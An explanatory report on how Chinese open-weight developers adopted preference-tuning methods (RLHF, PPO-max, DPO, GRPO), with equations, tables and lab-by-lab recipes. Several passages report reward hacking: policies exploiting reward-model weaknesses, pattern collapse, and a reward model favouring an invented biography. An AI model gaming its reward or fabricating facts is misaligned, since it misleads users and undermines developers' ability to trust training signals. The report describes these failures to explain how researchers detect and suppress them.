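# How alignment techniques spread through Chinese open-source model developer communities

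## China's open-weight developers and what alignment training does

Alignment training shapes how a language model behaves, including what it helps with, what it refuses and how truthful it is. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Chinese companies and research institutes make many of the world's most used language models, and they release many of them as open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, the billions of numbers that determine a model's output, and run or modify the model on their own machines. The developers also publish papers, code and sometimes datasets that show how they did the alignment training. Other developers, in China and abroad, adapt these methods and publish their own work.

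### From pretrained model to assistant

A freshly pretrained model predicts text. Given the question "Can I clean my bathroom with bleach and vinegar together?", it produces text that would be likely to follow the question on the web. That may be a correct answer, but it may equally be a second question about grout or a forum reply recommending the mixture, which releases toxic chlorine gas. The right answer can probably be recovered from the weights, since the pretraining text contains many warnings about bleach, but the model has not yet been trained to give it when someone asks.

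Developers first correct this with supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts paired with good answers, written by people or generated by another model, and train the model further on those pairs, using the same word-by-word prediction as before. The model learns to follow a question with an answer, and its reply becomes something like "No, that produces chlorine gas." But the training data contains only good examples. "Yes, but open a window" is also a fluent, polite reply in the right format, and imitation alone gives the model no direct signal that this reply is much worse.

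Preference tuning adds the missing comparison between answers. The developers sample two or more answers to the same question, and a person or another AI model judges which is better. Suppose the question is whether two products can be mixed. One answer is a no followed by four paragraphs of chemistry. The other is a short no, advice to leave the room and air it if the reader has already mixed them, and a suggestion to use one product at a time. If the judges pick the shorter answer, training makes answers like it more likely and answers like the longer one less likely. Methods differ mainly in how they turn these judgements into changes to the weights.

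For questions with a checkable answer, such as a sum or a piece of code, an automatic check can replace the judge, and developers now use a great deal of computing power for this kind of training. A recent model gives some idea of how much post-training (everything after pretraining, including alignment training) can change. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the Beijing company made its newest model by giving the previous one, Kimi K3, substantially more post-training. The score on Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. An internal test is weak evidence of general ability, but the two models share a pretrained base, so the gain should come from the additional post-training.

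Service-side filters are the last layer and sit outside the model. A company that runs a chatbot can use a keyword list or a small classifier to screen both users' questions and the model's answers. If a user asks how to get as much chlorine gas as possible out of household cleaners, a well-tuned model should refuse, but a filter can block the exchange even if the model would have answered. The filter may also wrongly block an innocent question about bathroom cleaners, since the two questions share most of their vocabulary. Someone who downloads the weights gets the effects of the model's training but not the filters.

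### Two senses of "alignment"

Engineers often use "alignment" for making a model do what its users prefer, such as following the instruction, keeping to the format, and writing a clear answer of sensible length. Choosing the short bathroom answer over the chemistry lecture is alignment in this sense. Safety researchers use the same word for making a capable system safe. That includes refusing to help with serious harm, as with the request for chlorine gas, and, for models that act on their own, staying honest and under human control.

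Developers can use the same alignment methods to make a model more helpful or safer. A preference dataset can hold pairs in which the clearer answer wins and pairs in which the refusal wins. The training procedure treats both kinds identically, so the result depends on what the developers asked the judges to prefer. Chinese developers can also use these methods to meet state rules on what public chatbots may say. A technique can therefore spread without its original purpose. A laboratory can adopt a preference-tuning method that others use for safety, apply it only to make chat answers more pleasant, and look the same to outsiders as the other adopters.

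The two aims sometimes conflict, most obviously in programming, where the skills used to find and fix a flaw overlap with those used to exploit one. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot promoted the model as a rival to the top American models in coding and said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. This is a safety measure, though it works by leaving material out of training. It suits an open-weight release because a separate filter would not have been included in the download.

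### The developers

*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), counts more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. A handful of them matter most for alignment methods.

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes Qwen, a model family that ranges from models small enough for a phone to very large ones. Other developers build on Qwen more than on any other family. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou startup that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and its reasoning model R1 drew worldwide attention to Chinese open-weight work in January 2025. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Moonshot AI, which counts Alibaba and Tencent among its investors, makes Kimi. MiniMax, another startup, is best known to open-model users for its M2 model.

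ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is more selective about what it releases. It focuses mainly on its own products, including the assistant Doubao, which passed 100 million daily users in December 2025. Its Seed research team has nevertheless released models for coding and for operating software interfaces, as well as a dataset for testing reasoning. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists these releases and describes research institutes that have put more effort into shared tools than into having the best single model. Shanghai AI Laboratory maintains OpenCompass, a system for testing models, and the data platform OpenDataLab. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory, maintains a collection of open tools called FlagOpen.

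University groups work with smaller models and publish papers, datasets and code. Tsinghua's researchers have close ties to Z.ai. A group at Peking University focuses on safety tuning. Fudan University released MOSS, one of China's first ChatGPT-style assistants, in early 2023.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the newest of the very large open releases. Moonshot posted its weights on Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models, in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it the largest open model in the world by number of parameters (weights). Its base model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

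In September, DeepSeek (2026) introduced the 552-billion-parameter V4.1-Flash as the smallest model of a new family, with a V4.1-Pro still to come. It then posted an October update of the Flash model for download. Xinhua reported in July that Alibaba would open the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8. In late August the Qwen team scheduled an open release of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a preview of its next architecture, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026).

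### The platforms

Much of the sharing happens on two American sites. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts code, and Hugging Face hosts models and datasets. Each has a Chinese counterpart: Gitee for code, and ModelScope, which belongs to Alibaba, for models. China Policy, a newsletter on Chinese policymaking, gives these sizes:

| Platform | Main use | Approximate size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub | Code | 150 million users |
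| Gitee | Code | 14 million users |
| Hugging Face | Models and datasets | More than 2 million models |
| ModelScope | Models | 170,000 models |

Smaller Chinese platforms exist as well. One of them, AtomGit, has more than 11 million registered users by the count in Chinese state media.

The Chinese sites are far from replacing the American ones, and China Policy thinks this is partly deliberate. The government encourages developers to use the international platforms, where they can use free resources and gain influence by contributing, and it treats the domestic ones as insurance against losing access. According to the newsletter Interconnected, whose writer once led GitHub's international expansion, developers protested loudly when China's national firewall blocked GitHub for a time in 2013, because they could not work without it. By 2018 China ranked second in the world in GitHub users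 and activity. The site still works there, with occasional disruption.

Chinese laboratories can often borrow techniques from one another through public pages on an American site, where developers in other countries can read the same files on the same day.

### What the firms publish and what they keep

In ordinary software, "open source" means that the public can read the source code and rebuild the program from it. With AI models, the phrase usually means open weights, as People's Daily explains. Weights are more like a finished program than its source code, because users can run and alter them but cannot retrace how the developer made them. Many people argue that a model should be called "open source" only if the developer also releases the training data and the code for pretraining and post-training. Meinhardt and colleagues note that few developers anywhere do this.

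A comparison of four Chinese model families (Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5) shows what a typical release contained in 2025. All four came with weights, a description of the architecture, and code. Their developers also published technical reports, between two days (R1) and two and a half weeks (Kimi K2) after launch. Developers usually withhold the training data, the preference data and much of the recipe, including the proportions of the data mix, the settings and the failed attempts. This is a serious gap for alignment training. A report may explain that the developers trained a scoring model on human judgements and give the equations, but omit the answers the judges compared and the instructions that set out what the model should refuse.

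Licences have also loosened. DeepSeek's terms for its V3 model in December 2024 limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. A month later it released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits nearly anything. Apache 2.0, a similarly permissive licence, then became close to the default for Chinese open models, according to Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026). Moonshot added one condition for Kimi K2, that very large commercial users credit the model. These licences help techniques spread because other developers can retrain the models and publish the results without negotiating with anyone.

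### Why they publish

The commercial motive is indirect. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and a company that builds on Qwen may rent Alibaba's servers. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business and work with clients who run the models on their own machines or another provider's. Meinhardt and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows how much money these strategies will make.

Researchers at the laboratories also see open release as a way to earn credibility with colleagues abroad. Interconnected traces this to an older "open source ethos" among Chinese programmers, who were tired of hearing that everything from China was stolen or copied and responded by building good software and giving it away. Competition also encouraged openness. Once R1 was free, a closed model of similar quality was harder to sell, and in June 2025 even Baidu, whose chief executive had been a prominent defender of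 closed models, released its Ernie 4.5 models openly.

The state has encouraged open-source AI since at least its 2017 national plan, mostly by creating favourable conditions rather than paying developers directly. Its role is easy to overrate, since DeepSeek seems to have had little if any direct state support before its success, and senior politicians took notice only afterwards. State support could also bring more control. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, describe an October proposal from China's commerce ministry to require approval before firms share certain AI technologies abroad, although the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source ones.

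None of these motives commits a firm to publishing its next model. In November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, although it had released those of earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Moonshot released the weights of its flagship that month. Companies seem to decide model by model whether to release weights, so the supply of new techniques from any one laboratory could shrink quickly.

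### Routes by which a technique can spread

- Papers and technical reports describe a method well enough for others to try it. Most of the popular papers on Hugging Face come from Chinese organisations, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and the Qwen team chief among them.
- Code saves other teams from rebuilding a method from its equations. With Kimi K3, Moonshot also released key parts of the infrastructure that it had used for training.
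- Datasets of example answers or preferences pass on the judgements themselves, mistakes included.
- Teacher models pass on behaviour through their outputs. DeepSeek trained small Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1's reasoning, and leading Chinese developers often use a very large model in this way to produce many smaller ones.
- People take know-how with them when they move between universities, institutes and companies, including the parts that never reach a paper.
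- Rules push many developers towards the same behaviour at once, since providers of influential public chatbots in China must pass a security assessment before launch.

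## How Chinese laboratories adopted RLHF and DPO, 2022 to 2024

Chinese laboratories took their first two preference-tuning methods from American papers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in early 2022. A Stanford group published a simpler alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), in May 2023, and four months later the Beijing startup Baichuan described using both. Neither method is central any more, as the leading Chinese laboratories have relied increasingly since 2025 on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question, often using automatic checks instead of human preferences.

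### RLHF step by step

RLHF starts with people comparing answers from a supervised fine-tuned model. People cannot judge every answer the model produces during a long training run, so developers first train a reward model to predict their judgements.

Turning comparisons into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate. Most laboratories use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the scores:

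$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points wins 88% of the time.

The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to minimise

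$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. If the reward model puts the preferred answer one point ahead, the loss for that pair is 0.31. If it puts it one point behind, the loss is 1.31.

The language model, which reinforcement-learning researchers call the policy and write as $\pi$, then answers new prompts, and training pushes it towards answers with high scores:

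$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those in its training data, so a policy that drifts too far can get high scores for bad answers. Without the penalty, the policy may also converge on a single high-scoring answer instead of producing varied ones.

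### PPO and its four models

Early RLHF systems mostly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017, to pursue this objective. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field, attributes its dominance to the way it combined learned rewards with control over drift. It needs four models in memory:

- The policy writes the answers and is the model that users will eventually get.
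- The reference model supplies the probabilities for the drift penalty.
- The reward model scores each finished answer.
- The critic, or value model, predicts at each token (a word or piece of a word) how much reward the answer will eventually earn.

The critic is there because the reward model gives only one score for a whole answer, while PPO adjusts the probability of each token in it. PPO uses the critic's predictions to estimate each token's advantage $A$, meaning how much better things went after that token than the critic expected. It then maximises

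$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. The clipping keeps each step small. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, a good token that had a probability of 0.20 earns no further credit once its probability reaches 0.22, until the policy writes a new batch of answers.

All this takes a lot of computing power. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes using four models of the same size, with the policy and critic in training and the other two frozen. Training a 7-billion-parameter chat model this way therefore requires memory for about 28 billion parameters, plus the working memory for training two of the models. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and Tsinghua University built for the ChatGLM assistant.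 Running PPO on a 32-billion-parameter model took at least eight servers, each with eight A100 chips, for two to three days. Generating the answers took more than 80% of the training time.

### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO pursues the same objective without a separate reward model, a critic or any sampling during training. It starts from a known result. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

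$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In other words, the best policy is the reference model with high-scoring answers made more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. But the equation can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the policy:

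$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, it cancels. Substituting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big]$$

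$\Delta_w$ is the log-probability of the preferred answer under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, and $\Delta_l$ is the same difference for the rejected answer.

DPO replaces the reward model with the policy's probabilities relative to a reference model's. Training then becomes a classification problem on a fixed set of preference pairs.

In the bathroom question, the short answer is preferred and the chemistry lecture is rejected. Here $\beta$ is set to 0.1. Before training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the margin inside the brackets is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. If training raises the short answer's log-probability by 2 and lowers the lecture's by 1, the short answer becomes about seven times as likely as before, and the lecture about a third as likely. The margin is then $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$, and the loss falls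 to about 0.554. The pair also has slightly less influence on the next update, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes in log-probability, however. If the short answer's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the lecture's by 4, the loss would still be 0.554, even though the good answer would have become less likely. Ordinary DPO also doesn't train on answers the policy would write halfway through training, because its pairs are fixed in advance.

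Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO was at least as good as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising text and holding short dialogues. Their largest model had 6 billion parameters, so it was unclear whether the result would hold for larger commercial chatbots.

### "Secrets of RLHF"

In mid-2023, a Chinese team that wanted to use PPO had the equations but few reliable instructions for implementing them. Training runs often failed, and it was hard to tell why. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) wrote *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* to address these problems. Most of them worked in Fudan University's language-processing group, and a few worked at ByteDance.

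"Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I: PPO", a 2023 paper from Fudan University, started from American materials. It used Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA as the base model, both in its original English version and in a version further pretrained on Chinese text. The English reward model was trained on 160,000 comparisons published by Anthropic. For the Chinese reward model, hired annotators labelled 39,000 pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness.

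During standard PPO training, the loss settled and the reward kept climbing, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 rated the answers as better. The policy was repeating patterns that the reward model overrated, which Zheng and colleagues called pattern collapse. The collapsed models wrote longer and more predictable answers, and their output probabilities had moved far from the reference model's. The team therefore recommended monitoring answer length, predictability and KL divergence instead of the reward.

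Training a policy against this reward model could reward fabrication, because the reward model made errors in scoring. In response to a question about who the gymnast Zou Kai is, one answer correctly gave a birth date in 1988 and described Zou as a world and Olympic champion. Another was longer and invented a different birthplace and career, but the reward model scored it much higher.

The Fudan group tested the common stabilising tricks one at a time. Dividing rewards by their running spread did little. Normalising them and cutting off extreme values helped, but longer runs could still collapse. A KL penalty at every token made the biggest difference to long runs. Anthropic had seen little effect from a very small penalty, but the Fudan group set it fifty times higher and found it critical. A bonus for varied answers could also work but was very sensitive to its settings. Skipping supervised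 fine-tuning failed altogether and badly damaged the model's language.

The resulting recipe, PPO-max, combined the following:

- rewards normalised and clipped using their past mean and spread
- a KL penalty at every token
- a critic that starts as a copy of the reward model and trains alone before the policy begins to change
- limits on the size of each update and on the critic's loss
- a small store of past answers, so that the policy learns mostly from recent ones
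- some ordinary next-word training on pretraining text, to preserve general knowledge

PPO-max training stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, human judges preferred the PPO-max model 62% of the time and the supervised model 5% of the time, with ties making up the rest. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, the gap narrowed to 44% versus 30%. When GPT-4 judged both models against ChatGPT on harmful prompts, PPO-max reduced losses to ChatGPT from 45% to 24% in English and from 37% to 29% in Chinese. The training also lowered scores on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, but mixing in pretraining text recovered part of the loss.

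These results come from small models, and the group acknowledged aiming for stability more than for the best final performance. Its release of the complete PPO-max code and both reward models probably mattered more than the scores, because other teams could start from a working system without paying for new labels. Two years later, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) still included PPO-max in its account of PPO.

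### What each laboratory used

Readers can trace the two methods from model to model in the laboratories' technical reports. The table also includes 01.AI, the Beijing startup that makes Yi.

| Model | Report | Preference tuning | Source of preference data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | September 2023 | PPO | Annotators' scores for answers by Qwen models |
| Baichuan 2 | September 2023 | PPO, with DPO for some safety fixes | Comparisons of answers by Baichuan 2 models |
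| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | DPO | Comparisons of answers by DeepSeek's chat models |
| Yi | March 2024 | None described | None; fewer than 10,000 hand-checked dialogues for supervised fine-tuning |
| InternLM2 | March 2024 | PPO, in three rounds | Up to 2.4 million pairs, with new human judgements between rounds |
| ChatGLM | April 2024 | PPO, with DPO for comparison | 221,866 human comparisons |
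| Qwen2 | July 2024 | DPO, first offline and then online | Prepared pairs, then pairs chosen by a reward model |
| Qwen2.5 | December 2024 | DPO, then GRPO | About 150,000 pairs from automatic checks, then a reward model |

Some Chinese laboratories were using PPO after others had adopted DPO. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhipu AI, two of the heaviest users of PPO, published their systems in spring 2024, after DeepSeek had chosen DPO. Alibaba switched from PPO to DPO, then returned to reinforcement learning with a reward model within months.

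The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) explains why Alibaba originally chose RLHF. Supervised fine-tuning worked, but the team thought it limited the model's creativity and ability to generalise, and was prone to overfitting. To test the gain from RLHF, the team asked three annotators to rank answers to 300 Chinese instructions. The 14-billion-parameter model with RLHF clearly beat the same model without it, though it still trailed GPT-4.

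At Baichuan, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Baichuan 2*, used DPO more narrowly, to repair specific weaknesses at the start of safety training with a small amount of labelled data. Annotators had already collected 200,000 prompts designed to make the model misbehave. After DPO, the team used PPO with a reward model that covered both helpfulness and harmlessness. Seven of the co-authors were at Peking University, and several of them also worked on Safe RLHF, the university's method for balancing those two aims, so Baichuan's expertise came partly from working with these researchers as well as from papers.

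By contrast, 01.AI's *Yi* (2024) reports no training beyond supervised fine-tuning, although the company had built software that could run both DPO and PPO. The developers had found that a small set of carefully written dialogues gave better results than several hundred thousand open-source examples. They repeatedly checked and rewrote every dialogue in response to user feedback, which was feasible because there were fewer than 10,000.

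Hou and colleagues independently tested DeepSeek's choice of DPO by comparing its 67-billion-parameter chat model with and without DPO on AlignBench, a set of 683 open-ended Chinese questions graded by GPT-4. DPO raised the overall score from 6.43 to 6.69 out of 10. Scores rose in seven of the eight categories, most in advanced Chinese and nearly as much in role-play, but fell in logical reasoning.

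Teams may also have copied the small practical settings that make PPO work. The Qwen team set the critic's learning rate five times higher than the policy's, trained the critic alone for the first 50 steps, and excluded the least likely tokens when sampling, with a cutoff of 0.9. Both learning rates, the 50 steps and the cutoff reappear in the InternLM2 report six months later. The InternLM2 team did not credit Qwen for these values, and it used a quarter of Qwen's KL penalty and did not clip the critic's loss. The shared values are fairly ordinary, so some of the overlap may be coincidence, but a shared codebase or borrowing seems at least as likely.

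Preference data did not transfer so easily between models. Yang and colleagues found that adding other models' answers did not improve the accuracy of Baichuan's reward model, so they used only answers from Baichuan's models. Qwen's reward model shows a similar pattern. Alibaba trained it first on a broad collection of comparisons and then on judgements of Qwen's own answers. The second step raised its accuracy on one of Qwen's test sets from 63% to 75%, but lowered it on the matching Anthropic set from 77% to 74%. Reward models apparently learn a good deal about the particular answers they have to rank, which makes published ones harder to reuse.

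In the discussion *Alignment Details*, Hugging Face user puffy310 asked whether Alibaba had used custom data for alignment and how it had collected that data. The Qwen team replied with a link to the technical report and wrote that it could not disclose more.

### InternLM2: one reward model, several standards

Shanghai AI Laboratory changed the reward model more than the algorithm. Meta had handled conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness in Llama 2 by training separate reward models, which takes more computation. For InternLM2, the laboratory trained one reward model and gave it a different written instruction for each kind of task, such as chat, poetry, code or mathematics. The same answer can receive different scores depending on the instruction. The policy does not receive these instructions.

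The team also changed the loss so that easy comparisons would not dominate the training. If $P$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the correct ranking, the loss for a pair is

$$-\Big(1 - 2\max\big(0,\, P - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big)^{2} \log P$$

When the reward model already ranks a pair of responses correctly with 90% confidence, the pair's loss is reduced to 4% of its normal value. At 60% confidence it is reduced to 64%, and a wrongly ranked pair keeps its full loss. A second penalty keeps the scores between −5 and 5, so that the team did not have to retune PPO whenever it replaced the reward model.

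The developers often replaced the reward model because the policy kept learning to exploit its weaknesses. After each round of PPO, they looked for tricks that the policy had learned and wrote comparisons in which the trick lost. Between 20 and 100 such pairs were enough to suppress a particular trick. In a slower process, professional annotators compared answers from different stages of training, which improved the reward model in general. The team went through three rounds of this. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.8 on the MMLU knowledge test before RLHF and 63.7 after it, so it lost little knowledge in training, though the test does not measure whether people liked its answers more.

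### ChatGLM: length, baselines and forgetting

Zhipu AI's team had a similar problem because annotators tend to prefer long, well-structured answers, and a reward model can learn to reward length and neglect content. Hou and colleagues grouped their comparisons by the difference in length between the two answers. Within each group, they balanced the number of cases in which the longer answer won and lost, so that length alone no longer predicted the winner.

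They also found that scores were hard to compare across tasks, since a high score for a mathematics answer may be ordinary for a poem. They therefore generated one reference answer to each prompt before PPO began. During training, they set the reward to the score of the policy's new answer minus the score of the reference answer. This kept the rewards near zero at the start and made training steadier.

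RLHF also weakened some of the model's existing abilities. When asked "who are you?", the model gave its name as ChatGLM after supervised fine-tuning but called itself "an AI assistant" after RLHF. It also sometimes produced broken JSON, a data format that other software has to read. The reward model was probably too coarse to detect such details. The team mixed a small number of human-written examples back into each training step to preserve these abilities.

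This was also one of the few direct comparisons of PPO and DPO at a commercial laboratory in these years. On AlignBench, the 32-billion-parameter model scored as follows:

| Version | Score out of 10 | Average answer length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.37 | 306 |
| DPO | 6.68 | 411 |
| PPO | 6.75 | 380 |

Both methods clearly improve on supervised fine-tuning, but the 0.07 gap between them is too small to show which is better. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so it may have scored DPO slightly too high and exaggerated the gain from both methods. Human judges' results for PPO were more modest. They preferred it to the supervised model on 30% of questions, preferred the supervised model on 15%, and called the rest a tie. Most of the benefit was in creative writing and role-play, with almost none in mathematics. It is perhaps surprising that the training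 worked this well, because the reward model agreed with human judgements only 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

Laboratories with limited hardware could easily accept DPO's small disadvantage, because DPO runs on the same software set-up as supervised fine-tuning and the answers can be generated beforehand. Zhipu still used a reward model to select pairs of answers with clearly different scores, so its version of DPO was simpler only during the training itself.

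### Qwen2 and Qwen2.5: DPO with fresh answers

Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes DPO in two stages. The offline stage used a prepared set of paired preferred and rejected answers. In the online stage, the model in training wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the model on that pair. The online stage addressed DPO's main weakness, its reliance on answers collected before training, while avoiding PPO's critic. However, it brought back the reward model and the sampling that DPO had removed.

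The team also wanted to limit the "alignment tax", the loss of general ability that preference tuning can cause. It used a technique from *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024), which blends each training update with the changes that supervised fine-tuning had already made to the weights.

By December 2024, Alibaba was choosing between DPO and GRPO according to what a reward model could judge. For mathematics, code, logic and instruction-following, the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes building DPO pairs mainly from automatic checks. The fine-tuned model answered new questions, and each pair used an answer that passed as the preferred example and one that failed as the rejected example. People and automated reviewers then checked the pairs. For qualities such as truthfulness, relevance, conciseness and harmlessness, the team trained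 a reward model and then used GRPO, sampling eight answers to each question. GRPO estimates how good an answer is by comparing it with the others in its group, so it doesn't need a critic, the model that had made PPO require so much computing power.

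## GRPO and its variants: a Chinese method that spread abroad

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in February 2024 in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Alibaba used the method for Qwen2.5, and DeepSeek used it to train R1 a year after the paper. Developers in Singapore, France and the United States then adopted and modified it. RLHF and DPO had spread in the opposite direction, from American papers to Chinese laboratories.

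### How GRPO works

GRPO compares each answer with the average for its group instead of with a critic's prediction. For each question $x$, the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, $y_1$ to $y_G$. A reward model or an automatic check gives each answer a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{SD}(r)}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $\text{SD}(r)$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. In the basic version, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Each token $t$ then contributes

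$$J_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\,\text{KL}_{i,t}$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ and the clipping work as in PPO. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, but DeepSeek moved this penalty from the reward into the objective. The objective sums these contributions within each answer, divides by the answer's length in tokens, $|y_i|$, and then averages over the group. Training maximises this average.

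Suppose the question is how many 30-centimetre square tiles cover a bathroom floor of 2.4 by 1.8 metres. The policy writes four answers, and only one gives the correct number, 48. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer's is about −0.58. Training makes every token of the correct answer more likely and every token of the others less likely. If three of the four had been correct, each correct answer's advantage would have been about +0.58 and the wrong one's about −1.73. If all four had been correct, every advantage would have been zero, so the model would have learned nothing from this question.

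For a 7-billion-parameter model, dropping the critic cuts the total in memory from about 28 billion parameters to 21 billion. If an automatic check also replaces the reward model, the total falls to 14 billion. Critics are also hard to train, because the reward arrives only at the end of an answer and the critic has to predict it from an unfinished one. But GRPO needs more sampling. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each question, and generating answers had already taken most of the training time in Zhipu's PPO system.

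DeepSeek trained on about 144,000 questions from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a set of Chinese school problems that the reinforcement learning had not used. The rewards came from a learned reward model, so GRPO does not depend on automatic answer checking, although people often treat the two as one method.

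The paper also found that reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer across many attempts correct more often, but hardly changed the chance that at least one attempt was correct. The training seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time.

### DeepSeek-R1: checks first, preferences last

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, went from pretraining to GRPO without supervised fine-tuning. It received one reward for correctness, which a program checked by comparing mathematical answers with known results or running code against tests. It received a second reward, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs.

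Each training step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this. Liu, Chen and colleagues later found similar self-correction in DeepSeek's base model before any reinforcement learning (*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, 2025). GRPO probably strengthened a habit the model had picked up in pretraining. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages used in pretraining contained answers by OpenAI's models.

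DeepSeek also published what had not worked. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, notes that the team tried rewarding individual reasoning steps and searching through a tree of possible solutions, but abandoned both approaches early on. Other laboratories could avoid the expense of trying them.

R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek used four stages:

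1. Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. GRPO on reasoning tasks with automatic checks, plus a reward for the proportion of words in the right language.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, which combined the best of the model's own reasoning with material on writing and general questions.
4. GRPO on a mixture of tasks, with automatic checks for reasoning and learned reward models for general requests.

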